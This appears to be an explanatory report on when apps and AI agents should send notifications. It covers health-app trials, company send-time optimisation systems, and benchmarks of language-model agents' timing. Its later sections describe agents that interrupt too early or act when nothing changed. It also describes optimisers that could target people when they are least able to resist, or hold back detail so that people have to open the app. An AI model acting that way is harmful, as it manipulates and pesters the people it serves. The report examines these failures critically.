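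The effect did not fade measurably over the 12 weeks, but JOOL was already careful about whom it messaged. It sent nothing before noon at weekends, and if people had not opened the app for a month, it left them alone for 15 days after each draw. On average, users were available only about 20 per cent of the time. The study also excluded the 62 per cent of people with the app installed who had notifications switched off. The 3.9 per cent therefore applies to people who had notifications switched on, at times when JOOL thought it wise to message them.

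### When the best message is none

*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a message helps more when the person is doing badly. The study followed 1,565 medical interns for 26 weeks. Interns are doctors in their first year of hospital training, and they have high rates of depression. Each week, the app randomly assigned each intern to receive messages about mood, physical activity or sleep, or no messages. In weeks with messages, it sent one at 15:00 on about half the days. The interns rated their mood daily, and a wristband recorded their steps and hours of sleep.

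| Previous week | Effect of a week of messages |
|---|---|
| Average mood 3 | Mood up by 0.19 points |
| Average mood 9 | Mood down by 0.12 points |
| 5,625 steps a day | 165 more steps a day |
| 12,100 steps a day | 60 fewer steps a day |
| 5 hours of sleep a night | 8 more minutes a night |
| 8 hours of sleep a night | 5 fewer minutes a night |

The effects are small in both directions, and NeCamp and colleagues found no effect on the interns' long-term mental health. The result for steps depends on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. A further analysis suggested that messages did not affect the steps or sleep of interns who were already doing well.

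NeCamp and colleagues recommend sending messages to improve mood only after a week in which the person's average mood was below 7. The median weekly average in the trial was 7.33, so under this rule the app should have sent none after more than half of the weeks. An app that contacts everyone on a schedule sends most of its messages to people who gain nothing from them, and it may annoy some of them and slightly worsen their mood.

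The interns' trial concerns vulnerability. It does not show whether 15:00 was a good time or whether a particular intern was on a ward round then. An agent may find it easier to learn about vulnerability than receptivity, since an inbox can show that a bill is still unpaid but seldom whether the inbox's owner is free to talk.

### What a phone can predict

Researchers have mostly tried to predict receptivity from data that phones already collect. In a 2019 study, Künzler and colleagues followed 189 people in Switzerland for six weeks as they used Ally, a chat-based coach that sets daily step goals. They recorded how quickly people answered and looked for links with the time of day, the phone's battery, whether the phone was locked, whether the person was sitting, walking or in a vehicle, and traits such as age and personality. Their best model did 77 per cent better than guessing on the F1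 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the good moments and raises few false alarms.

When the team rebuilt the model for iPhones, it scored 0.36, a large improvement on the 0.25 for guessing but still poor. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless put it into a new version of the app and let it choose when to send real messages. For three weeks, 83 people received up to three opening greetings a day, such as "Good morning" and their name. The app randomly chose how to time each one: at a random moment, at a moment chosen by the fixed model, or, from the eighth day, at a moment chosen by a model that kept learning from that person's replies. To keep participants' behaviour natural, the researchers told them that the study was about physical activity.

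People replied within ten minutes to 28 per cent of randomly timed greetings and to 39 per cent of those timed by the fixed model. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to reply at all to the fixed model's greetings. Replies to randomly timed greetings fell significantly over the three weeks, while quick replies to the fixed model's greetings held roughly steady. On average, the learning model did not do significantly better than random timing, but its results improved during the study and overtook the fixed model's around day 19. A software bug had kept it from running for the first participants, so it sent only 241 of the 2,023 greetings.

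The gap between 28 and 39 per cent probably overstates what the model can do. If the model found no good moment within half an hour, the app sent the greeting anyway and recorded it as randomly timed. Mishra and colleagues argue that half an hour after a random moment is still a random moment. But the model had by then rejected several moments in a row, so if it had any skill, these greetings went out at worse moments than average and lowered the figure for random timing. The app should have chosen random timing and the fixed model equally often, yet it recorded 1,091 randomly timed greetings and 691 from the fixed model, which suggests there were hundreds of these fallback cases.

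The outcome was also modest, since participants only had to answer a greeting that came before any advice. The study does not show that those who answered sooner walked more.

### Routines that move

Some apps ask users during setup to predict when messages will be convenient. OpenClaw's active hours work this way, as did a toothbrushing study that sent 69 people encouragement at the times they said they usually brushed. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, compared those times with 70 days of records from the participants' electronic toothbrushes. Among the half-days with both a message and some brushing, 47.6 per cent of the messages arrived after the person had brushed. The rest arrived an average of 2.2 hours before brushing.

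Some people had described their routine wrongly from the start, and others changed it during the study. Gullapalli and colleagues therefore built a model that estimates each person's next brushing time from past ones and schedules the message somewhat earlier, leaving a wider margin when the estimate is less certain. On the recorded data, the share of brushing sessions with a message scheduled in the preceding three hours rose from 43 to about 52 per cent. Moving everyone's message about an hour earlier raised the share by 4 points. For people with irregular routines, the model's estimates were no better than the times they had given. An early analysis of 20 people in a new trial that uses the model shows a similar gain, from 49 to 59 per cent, but it measures only whether the messages were on time, not whether people brushed better.

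None of these trials used a language model to choose when to send a message. They used small statistical models, and in the toothbrushing data a linear model did better than a neural network because each person supplied at most 140 observations. A new user has no observations yet, and for that stage the review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* recommends reasonable fixed times or random ones. A language model could use general knowledge of how people spend their days, and could read a person's calendar, but it would still need a record of how that person responds.

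### How much does timing add to sending?

In the Healthy Mind trial, reported in *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications*, Morrison, Hargood and colleagues (2017) gave 77 people one of three versions of a stress-management app. One version used the phone's location, movement and clock to learn when the user responded to messages, then sent more at similar moments. The other two sent a message at a random time between 17:00 and 20:00, one version every day and the other every three days.

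In the first two weeks, people viewed an average of 2.9 messages with sensor timing, 2.6 with daily messages and 1.3 with occasional ones. Sending more often doubled the number viewed, while using sensors hardly changed it. In all three groups, people viewed about 30 per cent of the messages they received. Those with sensor timing acted on a larger share, 25 per cent against 19, but 60 per cent of them stopped using the app within two weeks, against 42 per cent of those with daily messages. Each group had only 19 to 33 people, so these differences could be due to chance, and the study could have missed a useful advantage for sensors.

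Mishra and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the wrong sensor data and too short a learning period. Another likely reason is that the times chosen using Healthy Mind's sensors had to outperform early evening, which the researchers had picked because people tend to respond outside working hours, and which users could change. The Ally model had to outperform only random moments spread across the day, so some of its advantage may come from avoiding hours that a sensible person would avoid without sensors.

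JOOL's results by time of day fit this explanation. A message at 12:30, around the office workers' lunch break, raised the chance of a response by 8.8 per cent, compared with an average of 3.9 per cent over all six times. But Bidargaddi and colleagues picked out the best of the six times after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its advantage, and the margins of error overlap. Messages raised the chance of a response by 8.7 per cent at weekends and 2.5 per cent on weekdays, but that difference was not statistically significant.

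No trial measured the value of sending and the value of timing on the same scale, so their effects can't be separated precisely. Most of the gain in quick responses comes from sending a message at all. One message at a fixed hour more than tripled visits to Drink Less, with no prediction involved. Good timing might add about a third more quick replies compared with random moments, as in the Ally study, and perhaps none compared with a well-chosen fixed hour. These gains in attention help a sender who wants visits. Recipients could instead benefit from fewer messages, since figures from the interns' trial suggest that an app could drop more than half of its weeks of messages without worsening people's mood.

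## What do companies optimise when they choose a send time?

Health researchers usually test timing on a few hundred or a few thousand people, but large consumer apps can randomise millions and so detect gains of a fraction of a per cent. Send-time optimisation is the marketing term for using data about a person to choose the delivery time that maximises a measure the sender picks, called the objective. The methods differ in how much data they use about each person and how far ahead they look.

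### The hour with the most opens

The simplest method uses one hour for everybody. The company sends messages at different hours for a while and then keeps the hour with the highest value of:

opens at that hour ÷ messages sent at that hour

A per-person histogram applies the same formula to one person's history. Suppose someone opened 12 of the 40 messages they received at 08:00 and four of the five they received at 13:00. The open rate is 30 per cent in the morning and 80 per cent at lunchtime, so the method picks 13:00, based on only five messages. A cruder version that counts opens without dividing by messages sent would pick 08:00, mainly because the company sent most of its messages then. Neither version can assess 20:00, because this person has never received a message at that time. New users have no history, so the company has to use the common hour for them.

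Both methods also give the message credit for visits that would have happened without it. Meta (2022) ran into this on Instagram, which sent a daily digest of friends' stories to the people most likely to click on it. Many of them used the app so much that they would have seen the stories anyway. Meta therefore ran an experiment that dropped half of the eligible digests at random, and trained a model on the results to predict the following for each user:

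P(active if sent) − P(active if not sent)

Instagram then sent digests only where this difference was large. Meta says it sent substantially fewer digests with no decline in engagement, but gives no figures.

### Predicting the next visit

Meta's model decides who gets a digest. To choose the time as well, a sender needs to know how the effect of sending changes from hour to hour. LinkedIn's approach, first presented in 2019, was a survival model, a technique from medicine that estimates the time until an event such as a heart attack. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used it to estimate the time until a person's next visit.

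Survival models can handle incomplete observations. If LinkedIn sends a notification on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the person visits on Wednesday, the company knows only that they would have taken more than a day to return after Monday's message alone. A survival model can use that information, while a standard classifier has to credit the visit to one message or to both. When predicting visits in the next four hours, the survival model scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.58 for a standard classifier with the same inputs.

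LinkedIn applied the model to news that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. These notifications only raised the number on the app's icon, called the badge. Every four hours the system checked each person's queue and sent a notification if the following exceeded a fixed threshold:

(P(visit if sent) − P(visit if not sent)) ÷ P(visit if not sent)

Suppose a notification raises one person's chance of visiting from 10 to 14 per cent and another's from 60 to 66 per cent. The second person's gain is larger in percentage points, but the formula gives 0.4 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. With a threshold of 0.2, only the person who rarely visits gets the notification. In the fitted model, the gain also grows with the time since the last visit or notification, so the rule spaces messages out without a separate limit.

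In a one-week test, the model produced 1.86 per cent more sessions (separate visits) than sending everything at once, but only 0.67 per cent more than a rule of thumb that sent a notification when the badge showed 0 or 1. The rule of thumb must therefore have achieved about 1.2 per cent by itself, nearly two-thirds of the total gain. As in the health trials, the prediction model added little to a sensible simple rule. The model had a clearer advantage on click rate, which was 4.48 per cent higher than under the rule of thumb.

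### Learning by trying

A histogram never tries an hour that it has no data on. A bandit, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos, does. It repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, observes a reward and shifts towards the options that pay best, while still trying the others now and then. Its objective is the sum of the immediate rewards:

reward from message 1 + reward from message 2 + …

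A bandit algorithm could choose among hours of the day, but Duolingo's 2020 bandit, described in *Hi, it's Duo*, chose the wording of each learner's daily practice reminder. It did not choose the time, although Agrawal's survey *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) lists timing among the things the bandit improved.

The bandit is relevant to timing because it accounts for repetition. A reminder that worked yesterday works less well today, so Duolingo subtracts a penalty that fades:

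score − penalty × ½^(days since last use ÷ half-life)

In an invented example, template A scores 0.05 and template B 0.04, the penalty is 0.03 and the half-life is 15 days. Fifteen days after its last use, A's adjusted score is 0.035, so the system sends B if B has not been used lately. After 24 days, A's score is higher again. Some templates, such as those that mention a streak of daily practice, can go only to some learners. For these, the bandit compares eligible learners who got the template with eligible learners who got another one.

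Duolingo's released data cover 200 million reminders over 35 days and record whether each learner responded as intended within two hours. Yan reports in *Push Notifications*, a practitioner's review, that Duolingo's bandit algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5 per cent, completed lessons by 0.4 per cent and the retention of new users by 2 per cent.

Instagram later added a similar penalty. According to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), its models decide who gets a notification, when, and with what content, optimising for click rate and measures such as time spent. Without the penalty, they tended to send notifications about the same friend or feature repeatedly. The penalty multiplies a notification's score by a factor below 1 for each way it resembles a recent one. In an invented example with factors of 0.7 for the same author and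 0.8 for the same feature, a score of 0.10 falls to 0.056. Meta reports fewer notifications a day and a higher click rate, again without figures.

### Why a reward for opens always favours sending

A system that earns a point each time someone opens a message, and considers only the current message, will always send. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Should I send this notification?*, their paper on Twitter's notifications. Sending always earns more on average, because a sent message has some chance of being opened and an unsent one has none.

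In an example with invented numbers, an app has 1,000 users and two days to plan. On Monday it has only a dull notification, which 5 per cent of recipients would open. On Tuesday it has a good one, which 30 per cent would open. Each notification leads 1 per cent of recipients to switch off the app's notifications.

On Monday the system sends the dull notification because it gets 50 opens that way and none otherwise. Ten people then switch notifications off. On Tuesday it reaches the remaining 990 people and gets 297 opens, for a total of 347. If it had sent nothing on Monday, the total would have been 300. Even a system that counts opens on both days would therefore send the dull notification, because losing ten people reduces Tuesday's opens by only three. Most of the loss comes later, outside the period it counts.

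If the company subtracts ten opens for every person who switches notifications off, Monday's message gains 50 opens and loses 100. Sending on both days scores about 148 and sending only on Tuesday scores 200, so the system skips Monday. If the penalty were below about 4.7 opens per person, the system would send Monday's dull notification too.

### Counting the days after the message

Reinforcement learning offers another way to make the future count. The system learns a rule for a whole sequence of decisions and judges each one by everything that follows. O'Brien and colleagues replaced Twitter's reward per open with this objective:

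open now + γ × next open + γ² × the one after + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, an open ten notifications from now is worth 0.35 times as much as an open now. At 0, the system ignores future opens and always sends.

The system then needed an estimate of how today's notification affects whether people open later ones. Twitter's logs showed that people who had just opened several notifications in a row were more likely than usual to open the next, and that people who had ignored several were less likely to. The notifications may not have caused all of this pattern, because someone who ignores Twitter on weekdays and reads it at weekends would produce the same runs. The logs contained no randomised decisions that could separate the two explanations, so the team assumed that a fixed share of the pattern was causal and tried different shares. It used these assumptions to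 calculate how likely an open had to be before a notification was worth sending, for each of six types of user and each run of opened or ignored notifications.

The test lasted 33 days. The table shows changes relative to Twitter's existing system, which sent a notification whenever the predicted chance that the user would open it passed a hand-tuned threshold.

| Version | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
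|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| 20% assumed causal, limit raised by 2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| 40% assumed causal, usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| 60% assumed causal, limit raised by 1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues single out the 20 per cent version, which sent fewer notifications, got about 1.7 per cent more opens in total and slightly raised daily use. But the version that sent everything raised daily active users twice as much, so a company that looked only at that number would have kept sending. The case for sending fewer is that too many notifications eventually lead people to switch them off or ignore them. The test could not settle whether people would switch them off, because this is so rare that no version differed significantly from the existing system. The two versions that sent the fewest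 notifications lost some daily users, and the 33-day test was too short to show whether those users would have come back.

LinkedIn used reinforcement learning to choose delivery times directly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) applied it to the queue that the survival model had managed. Every few hours, the new system had the same two options, to send the top notification or to put it back and decide again later. It was trained to maximise the discounted number of future visits, with one point for each interval in which the person visited. It compared sending now with what it could gain by waiting, as an assistant has to when its owner is in a meeting.

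The method is "offline" because the system learns from records instead of experimenting on users as it goes. For one week, LinkedIn replaced some of the old system's decisions with random ones for a small share of users. A neural network then learned from those records to predict how many future visits would follow sending and how many would follow waiting. Learning this way is unreliable. In a simulation, only 38 of 128 versions trained with different settings did better than the system that had produced the training data, so LinkedIn had to screen candidates before trying one on real users.

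The chosen version raised sessions by 0.30 per cent compared with the survival model, while sending 3.49 per cent fewer notifications. Click rate rose by 4.53 per cent, and people unfollowed notifications 4.37 per cent less often, which the researchers attribute mainly to the lower volume. The test lasted a week, and they do not know whether the gains would hold over about a year.

A newer LinkedIn system also chooses the channel. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on past sequences of decisions and their results, which were measured by predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for notification volume. LinkedIn specifies a good result, and the model chooses a badge, a push notification or nothing, depending on which usually preceded such a result. In a one-week test on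 2 per cent of users, sessions rose by 0.72 per cent and notification volume fell by 1.68 per cent compared with an earlier reinforcement-learning system.

### The price of a lost recipient

In the two-day example, the company simply declared that a lost recipient was worth ten opens. Pinterest estimated the price from data. As Yan describes it, Pinterest assigned people random weekly limits on notifications and recorded who unsubscribed. It analysed the limit and not the number each person received, because people who unsubscribe early receive few messages and would make low volumes look dangerous. It also measured how active people were in the fifth week after unsubscribing. The value of a weekly volume is then:

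P(unsubscribes) × activity without notifications + P(stays) × activity with notifications

Pinterest cut volume by 6 to 24 per cent, while click rates rose by 11 to 31 per cent and engagement by 1 to 3 per cent. In this formula, the penalty for an unsubscription is only the visits the company loses. There is no penalty if someone is annoyed enough to unsubscribe but visits as often as before, or if someone equally annoyed never finds the setting.

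The most ambitious published system belongs to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, which has more than a billion users. Its earlier system planned each person's notifications the day before. In the new one, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe, one component chooses when the system should next consider a person, up to 24 hours ahead. When that time comes, another component decides whether to send. Events such as a favourite creator going live can also start the process. OpenClaw's periodic check, by comparison, runs every 30 minutes by default. The objective is a sum over the day:

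visit − λ × switching notifications off

The weight λ sets how much a lost recipient matters. It varies between 0 and 1 during training, and staff can change it later without retraining the system. If a visit and a switch-off each count as one event, losing a recipient never outweighs a single visit, so the app in the two-day example would send the dull notification.

In a 14-day test, active days rose by 0.28 per cent and the number of people who switched notifications off fell by 1.9 per cent. The system also spaced notifications further apart. But early results can mislead, as a separate comparison of two ways to calculate the reward shows. With the simpler calculation, the gain in activity rose sharply at first and then shrank almost to zero, while with the other it kept rising and then held steady.

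The better calculation also changed how many notifications people got. The share of users who received more than 30 a day fell by 9.3 per cent, and the share who received none fell by 4.1 per cent. The share who received 1 to 20, a range Zhang and colleagues call moderate, rose by 20.3 per cent.

### Agents that choose for marketers

LinkedIn and Douyin built these systems for their own apps, but other companies can now subscribe to similar ones. Braze, which sells customer-messaging software, bought the decision-engine company OfferFit in 2025 and released its Decisioning Studio later that year. Its agents use reinforcement learning to pick the channel, message, offer, time and frequency for each customer. Braze's *AI decision making* describes three components: a list of permitted actions, which can include sending nothing; a goal, such as renewal or revenue; and a feedback signal, such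 as a click, a purchase or a cancelled subscription.

Braze says that clients can optimise "any KPI" (key performance indicator). Braze's *How AI Decisioning Transforms Marketing (A Complete Guide)* (2026) gives retention and the profit a customer brings over time as examples. A client could include complaints in the goal, but the method doesn't require it, and an agent that optimises only revenue could learn to contact people when they are least able to resist.

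Aampe, a competitor, describes its approach and a field experiment with four products in *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025). A longer study, *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026), followed 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app for 11 months. All three researchers work for Aampe, so the figures are the vendor's own. The study randomly assigned 90 per cent of users to the agents and the rest to the app's usual messages. For each user, the agents assembled a message from parts written by marketers and chose the hour, day, frequency and channel. They used a bandit method that rewards app opens, signs of interest and purchases.

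In the first four months, while marketers kept supplying new material, the number of days on which people opened the app from a push notification rose by 65 per cent. Days with any engagement rose by 2.8 per cent and days with a purchase by 0.3 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.24 points. For the next seven months the agents worked alone. The gain in days with an open from a notification fell to 57 per cent, and the gain in days with a purchase fell to 0.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. All the gains were declining towards the end.

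The agents barely changed how often people ordered, so a client who looked only at opens from notifications would greatly overestimate their effect on the business. The study reports neither how many messages the agents sent nor how many people opted out, so readers can't tell how much the agents bothered people to get the extra opens.

Language models do less in these systems than the word "agent" suggests. Jeunen and colleagues propose using them in future to generate parts of messages. Agrawal treats timing as a separate stage in which language models are not directly involved. In assistants such as OpenClaw, by contrast, a language model writes the message and decides whether to send it.

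### What the sender's measure leaves out

These objectives have improved in ways that help recipients. A system that counts future visits can score better by holding back a dull notification, and LinkedIn and Twitter both sent fewer messages as a result. A sender and a recipient can also want the same thing. People install Duolingo to practise, so a reminder that leads to a lesson probably benefits both them and the company.

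The company's interests match the recipient's less closely when the company optimises for attention. *HGenPush* (2026), which describes the notification system of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, reports more daily users, more clicks and 0.148 per cent more time in the app as successes. Someone who is trying to watch fewer videos would count the extra time as a failure. Douyin's system is rewarded for a visit only if the person has not yet opened the app that day. As the evening goes on, it therefore becomes more likely to message very active users who have stayed away, including those who are deliberately taking the day off.

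A company can also cut its total number of messages while sending more to some people. When Pinterest reduced its email volume, it sent fewer emails to its most active users and more to those who visited on only one to three days a month. These less active users then clicked and visited more, which Pinterest counted as a gain, though they may have preferred to visit infrequently.

Companies do try to estimate what people want, but from the same behaviour, such as clicks and visits. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the predictions behind Facebook's notifications, including how likely a person is to open the app after receiving one and how likely they are to want it. The signals for wanting it include how many notifications of that type the person has clicked and how long ago they last used Facebook. But people also click on things they later wish they had ignored, and O'Brien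 and colleagues acknowledge that opening a notification does not guarantee that the person got any value from it. The published tests count visits, opens, clicks, purchases and opt-outs, and none reports asking people whether they were glad to be contacted.

Rewarding a system for visits affects the content of its messages as well as their timing. LinkedIn's badge shows only a number, so people have to open the app to find out what it refers to, and the system is rewarded when they do. If a personal assistant were rewarded in the same way, "you have a bill due" would get a higher reward than a message with the amount and a payment link, because the owner could deal with the second message without opening the assistant.

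## How well do language-model agents choose the moment?

LinkedIn, Twitter and Douyin had records of how very large numbers of people responded to earlier notifications. An assistant such as OpenClaw has no such records for a new owner, so its language model has to judge when to contact them mostly from general knowledge. Several research groups tested this judgement in 2026, and in most of their tests the models spoke too early or too often.

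### Fifteen models in a group chat

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated timing in *When Should AI Chime In?* by fixing each message in advance, so a model only had to decide whether and when to add it to a conversation. They published the resulting benchmark, PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in Chat), in October.

For the dataset, 89 people, many of them from universities, chatted by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes. Each group either planned a trip or event or discussed a research topic. The 35 conversations contain 2,194 turns, or posted messages. Participants then reread their own conversation and wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes, producing 384 candidates. For each one, group members marked the best turn to add it after and the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or said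 that it should not appear at all. They made 1,091 of these judgments. They could then see one another's answers and change their own, and they kept their original best turn in 85 per cent of the judgments they revisited.

People agreed more about the acceptable range than about the exact turn. A whole group chose the same best turn for only 30 per cent of messages, but for 77 per cent everyone accepted at least one of the same turns. Some messages had several good turns. One snack suggestion fitted when the group first mentioned food and again when it returned to the subject much later. The researchers therefore scored models separately on whether they matched anyone's best turn and whether they landed in anyone's acceptable range.

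The study tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the live condition, the conversation appeared one turn at a time, and after each turn the model answered yes or no to adding the message, with no way to take back a yes. In another condition, the model could see five turns further before committing, and in a third, it read the whole transcript and picked a turn.

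| Who chose the turn | Hit someone's best turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When models had the whole transcript, they nearly always found an acceptable place for a message, so they could tell what it was about and where it fitted. When they had to decide during the conversation, they placed 46.4 per cent of messages before anyone's acceptable range began and 1.0 per cent after every range had ended. On average, participants placed messages about halfway through a conversation, and models about a quarter of the way through.

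The lay people were recruited from an online platform and had not taken part in the chats. They earned a bonus for landing in an acceptable range, but 39.7 per cent of their placements were still too early. Their lead over the models is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report the sample as 192 placements in one part of the paper and 331 in another, and even with 331, the lay people's score of 23.7 per cent has a margin of error of more than four points, about as large as the gap. The models' scores also varied widely, from 6.2 per cent for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 32.8 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did better than the lay people. The results support the conclusion that choosing a moment live is hard for everyone, and that most of these models are bad at it.

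### Why the models spoke too early

Thirteen of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. The researchers had another language model classify the explanations these models gave when they said yes. In 92.8 per cent of cases, the models argued only that the message was relevant to the current point in the conversation. They argued that this was the right moment in 7.0 per cent of cases, and considered waiting for a later one in 0.14 per cent.

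An agent makes this mistake when it interrupts a dull meeting to mention a bill that could have waited an hour. The models considered whether the message had some value now but did not compare that with its value later. However, the 0.14 per cent covers only cases where a model decided to speak. It leaves out cases where a model considered waiting and then waited, so it can't show how often models considered waiting.

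The form of the task also produces early errors. A model has to say no after every turn until the right one arrives, and a single wrong yes ends the attempt. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly saying yes after each turn, and the acceptable range opens after 25 turns, its chance of speaking too early is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent. Lay people face the same problem, which may be why so many of their placements were early too.

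Periodic checks work the same way. OpenClaw checks 48 times a day, so at the same 2 per cent error rate its owner would get at least one needless message on 62 per cent of days. An agent that checks this often therefore has to be far more reliable at each check than one that checks twice a day.

### What a group chat cannot show about a phone at night

Everyone in the PITCH conversations was awake, at a keyboard and taking part in a paid session, so a badly timed message only distracted them briefly and perhaps changed the subject. An agent deciding whether to call someone at 02:00 has to judge whether they are asleep, whether the matter can wait until morning, and whether a silent email would do. A single-channel chat requires none of these judgments. The benchmark also measures time in turns, and the transcripts given to the models had no clock times.

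Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were that a message should not appear, which is unsurprising, since participants had written the messages to be useful. By contrast, an agent that checks an inbox every half hour will mostly find nothing worth reporting. Each test also covered only one message, so the results don't show how a person feels about the fifth message of the evening. Participants chose the best turn after the conversation was over, when they knew how it had gone, and might have wanted something else at the time.

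### Other definitions of the right moment

Four other tests use different evidence and definitions. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did on their screens. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether agents could follow plans made in messaging chats. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a phone and its owner for a benchmark called Pare-Bench. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz, 2026) used recordings of people following instructions through a headset.

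| Test | The right moment | Is silence ever right? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues | When the person actually turned to an AI model | Yes, at similar moments when they did not | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-VL-Plus, two small open models |
| ProEvent, Li and colleagues | An interval in which a plan changed | Yes, in every other interval | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and R1, Qwen3 in three sizes |
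| Pare-Bench, Nathani and colleagues | When the simulated owner accepts the proposal | Not scored, though fewer proposals count as better | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, three small open models |
| Next-step study, Andrist and colleagues | When the objects are in the state the step requires | Yes, until then | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 Vision |

ProAgentBench draws on more than 500 hours of screen recordings, mostly from student volunteers. Half of the test moments are ones at which the person went on to consult an AI model. An agent that always spoke would therefore be right about 50 per cent of the time. The best model working from a prompt alone, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 64.4 per cent. Qwen3-VL-Plus spoke up at 97 per cent of the moments when people wanted help, but its other scores imply that it also did so at about 91 per cent of the moments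 when they did not. (A small model trained on 741 of the recorded examples reached 74.0 per cent.)

The definition has a serious gap because it leaves out needs that people haven't noticed. Someone who has forgotten a bill won't open an AI model to ask about it, so the benchmark would count a reminder as a false alarm.

ProEvent is a stricter test of whether agents stay silent when they should. The agent reads chats at fixed intervals and keeps the user's calendar up to date, so it should do nothing when no plan has changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 acted in 96.5 per cent of those quiet intervals and GPT-5.1 in 24.0 per cent, while people doing the same task never did. When the prompt required DeepSeek-V3.2 to first reason about whether it needed to respond, its false-alarm rate fell to 26.5 per cent, and the share of real changes it missed fell from 21.9 to 8.5 per cent. Developers could easily try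 the same instruction. However, a false alarm in this test is a wrong calendar entry and interrupts nobody, and a language model wrote the chats.

In Pare-Bench, the assistant watches a simulated owner use a phone and may propose a task, such as adding soap to a shopping list after a flatmate texts that they have run out. Another model, GPT-5-mini, plays the owner and can accept, reject, or read more before answering. Nathani and colleagues treat reading more as a sign that the proposal came too early.

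Claude 4.5 Sonnet made a proposal on 12.8 per cent of its turns, and the simulated owner accepted 78 per cent of its proposals. GPT-5 made proposals on 28.1 per cent of its turns, and the owner accepted 70 per cent. The owner went off to read more after 18 per cent of Claude's proposals, 23 per cent of GPT-5's and 75 per cent of those from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The best models completed only 42 per cent of the 143 scenarios. The simulated owner doesn't sleep or lose patience. Every scenario also gives the assistant something to do, so the benchmark can't show whether it would leave its owner alone on a day when nothing needed doing.

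Few of these tests record what it was like for people to receive the messages. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did survey 20 people who had tried an assistant on smart glasses, and 85 per cent said they would use it in daily life. That result is about the whole product, so it is only weak evidence about the assistant's timing.

### When to give the next instruction

In the next-step study, people wearing a headset made things such as a notebook or a badge while an assistant read out the instructions. The original assistant waited until they said they had finished a step. Andrist and colleagues used recordings of 1,179 steps to test whether a model could tell by itself when to go on. They judged whether a step was finished by the state of the objects, because people's movements can be misleading. For example, someone may place a cup correctly and then keep nudging it.

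Speaking too soon can make a person leave a step unfinished, so the researchers counted the steps in which the model spoke at the wrong moment. They also measured how much waiting it saved, as a share of what perfect timing would have saved. They compared the model with a timer set to the time an expert had taken on the same step.

| Method | Spoke at a wrong moment | Share of possible time saved |
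|---|---|---|
| Timer, expert's time | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Timer, expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4, checking a camera image every second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking video every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0% | 31.9% |

Few combinations of model and prompt beat the timers. Gemini with video gave the most accurate second-by-second answers, at 82.6 per cent, but it spoke at a wrong moment in nearly half of the steps. As in the group chats, a single early yes was enough to make it speak too soon. When Gemini instead estimated how long a step would take, waited that long and then checked again, it made far fewer mistakes than the cautious timer and saved more time. GPT-5.1 did badly with the same method, speaking at a wrong moment in 48.8 per cent of steps. OpenClaw's pacing setting similarly lets the model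 propose its next check, so how well it works probably depends on the model too.

An agent that detects every finished step must still decide whether to speak, and the right choice depends on what the learner already knows. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of human instructors guiding people through tasks. When learners had the recipe and worked at their own pace, instructors said nothing after 69.6 per cent of completed steps, compared with 21.9 per cent when learners depended on the instructor for each step.

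Zhao and colleagues also scored systems from 0 to 1 on whether they gave necessary guidance correctly and in time without being asked. Human instructors scored above 0.88, while no system, including Gemini 3.8 Live and the researchers' own agent, scored above 0.07. When the researchers made Gemini speak only at the right moments, its score on the self-paced recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26. Timing was therefore a large part of the problem, but Gemini still usually failed to say the right thing.

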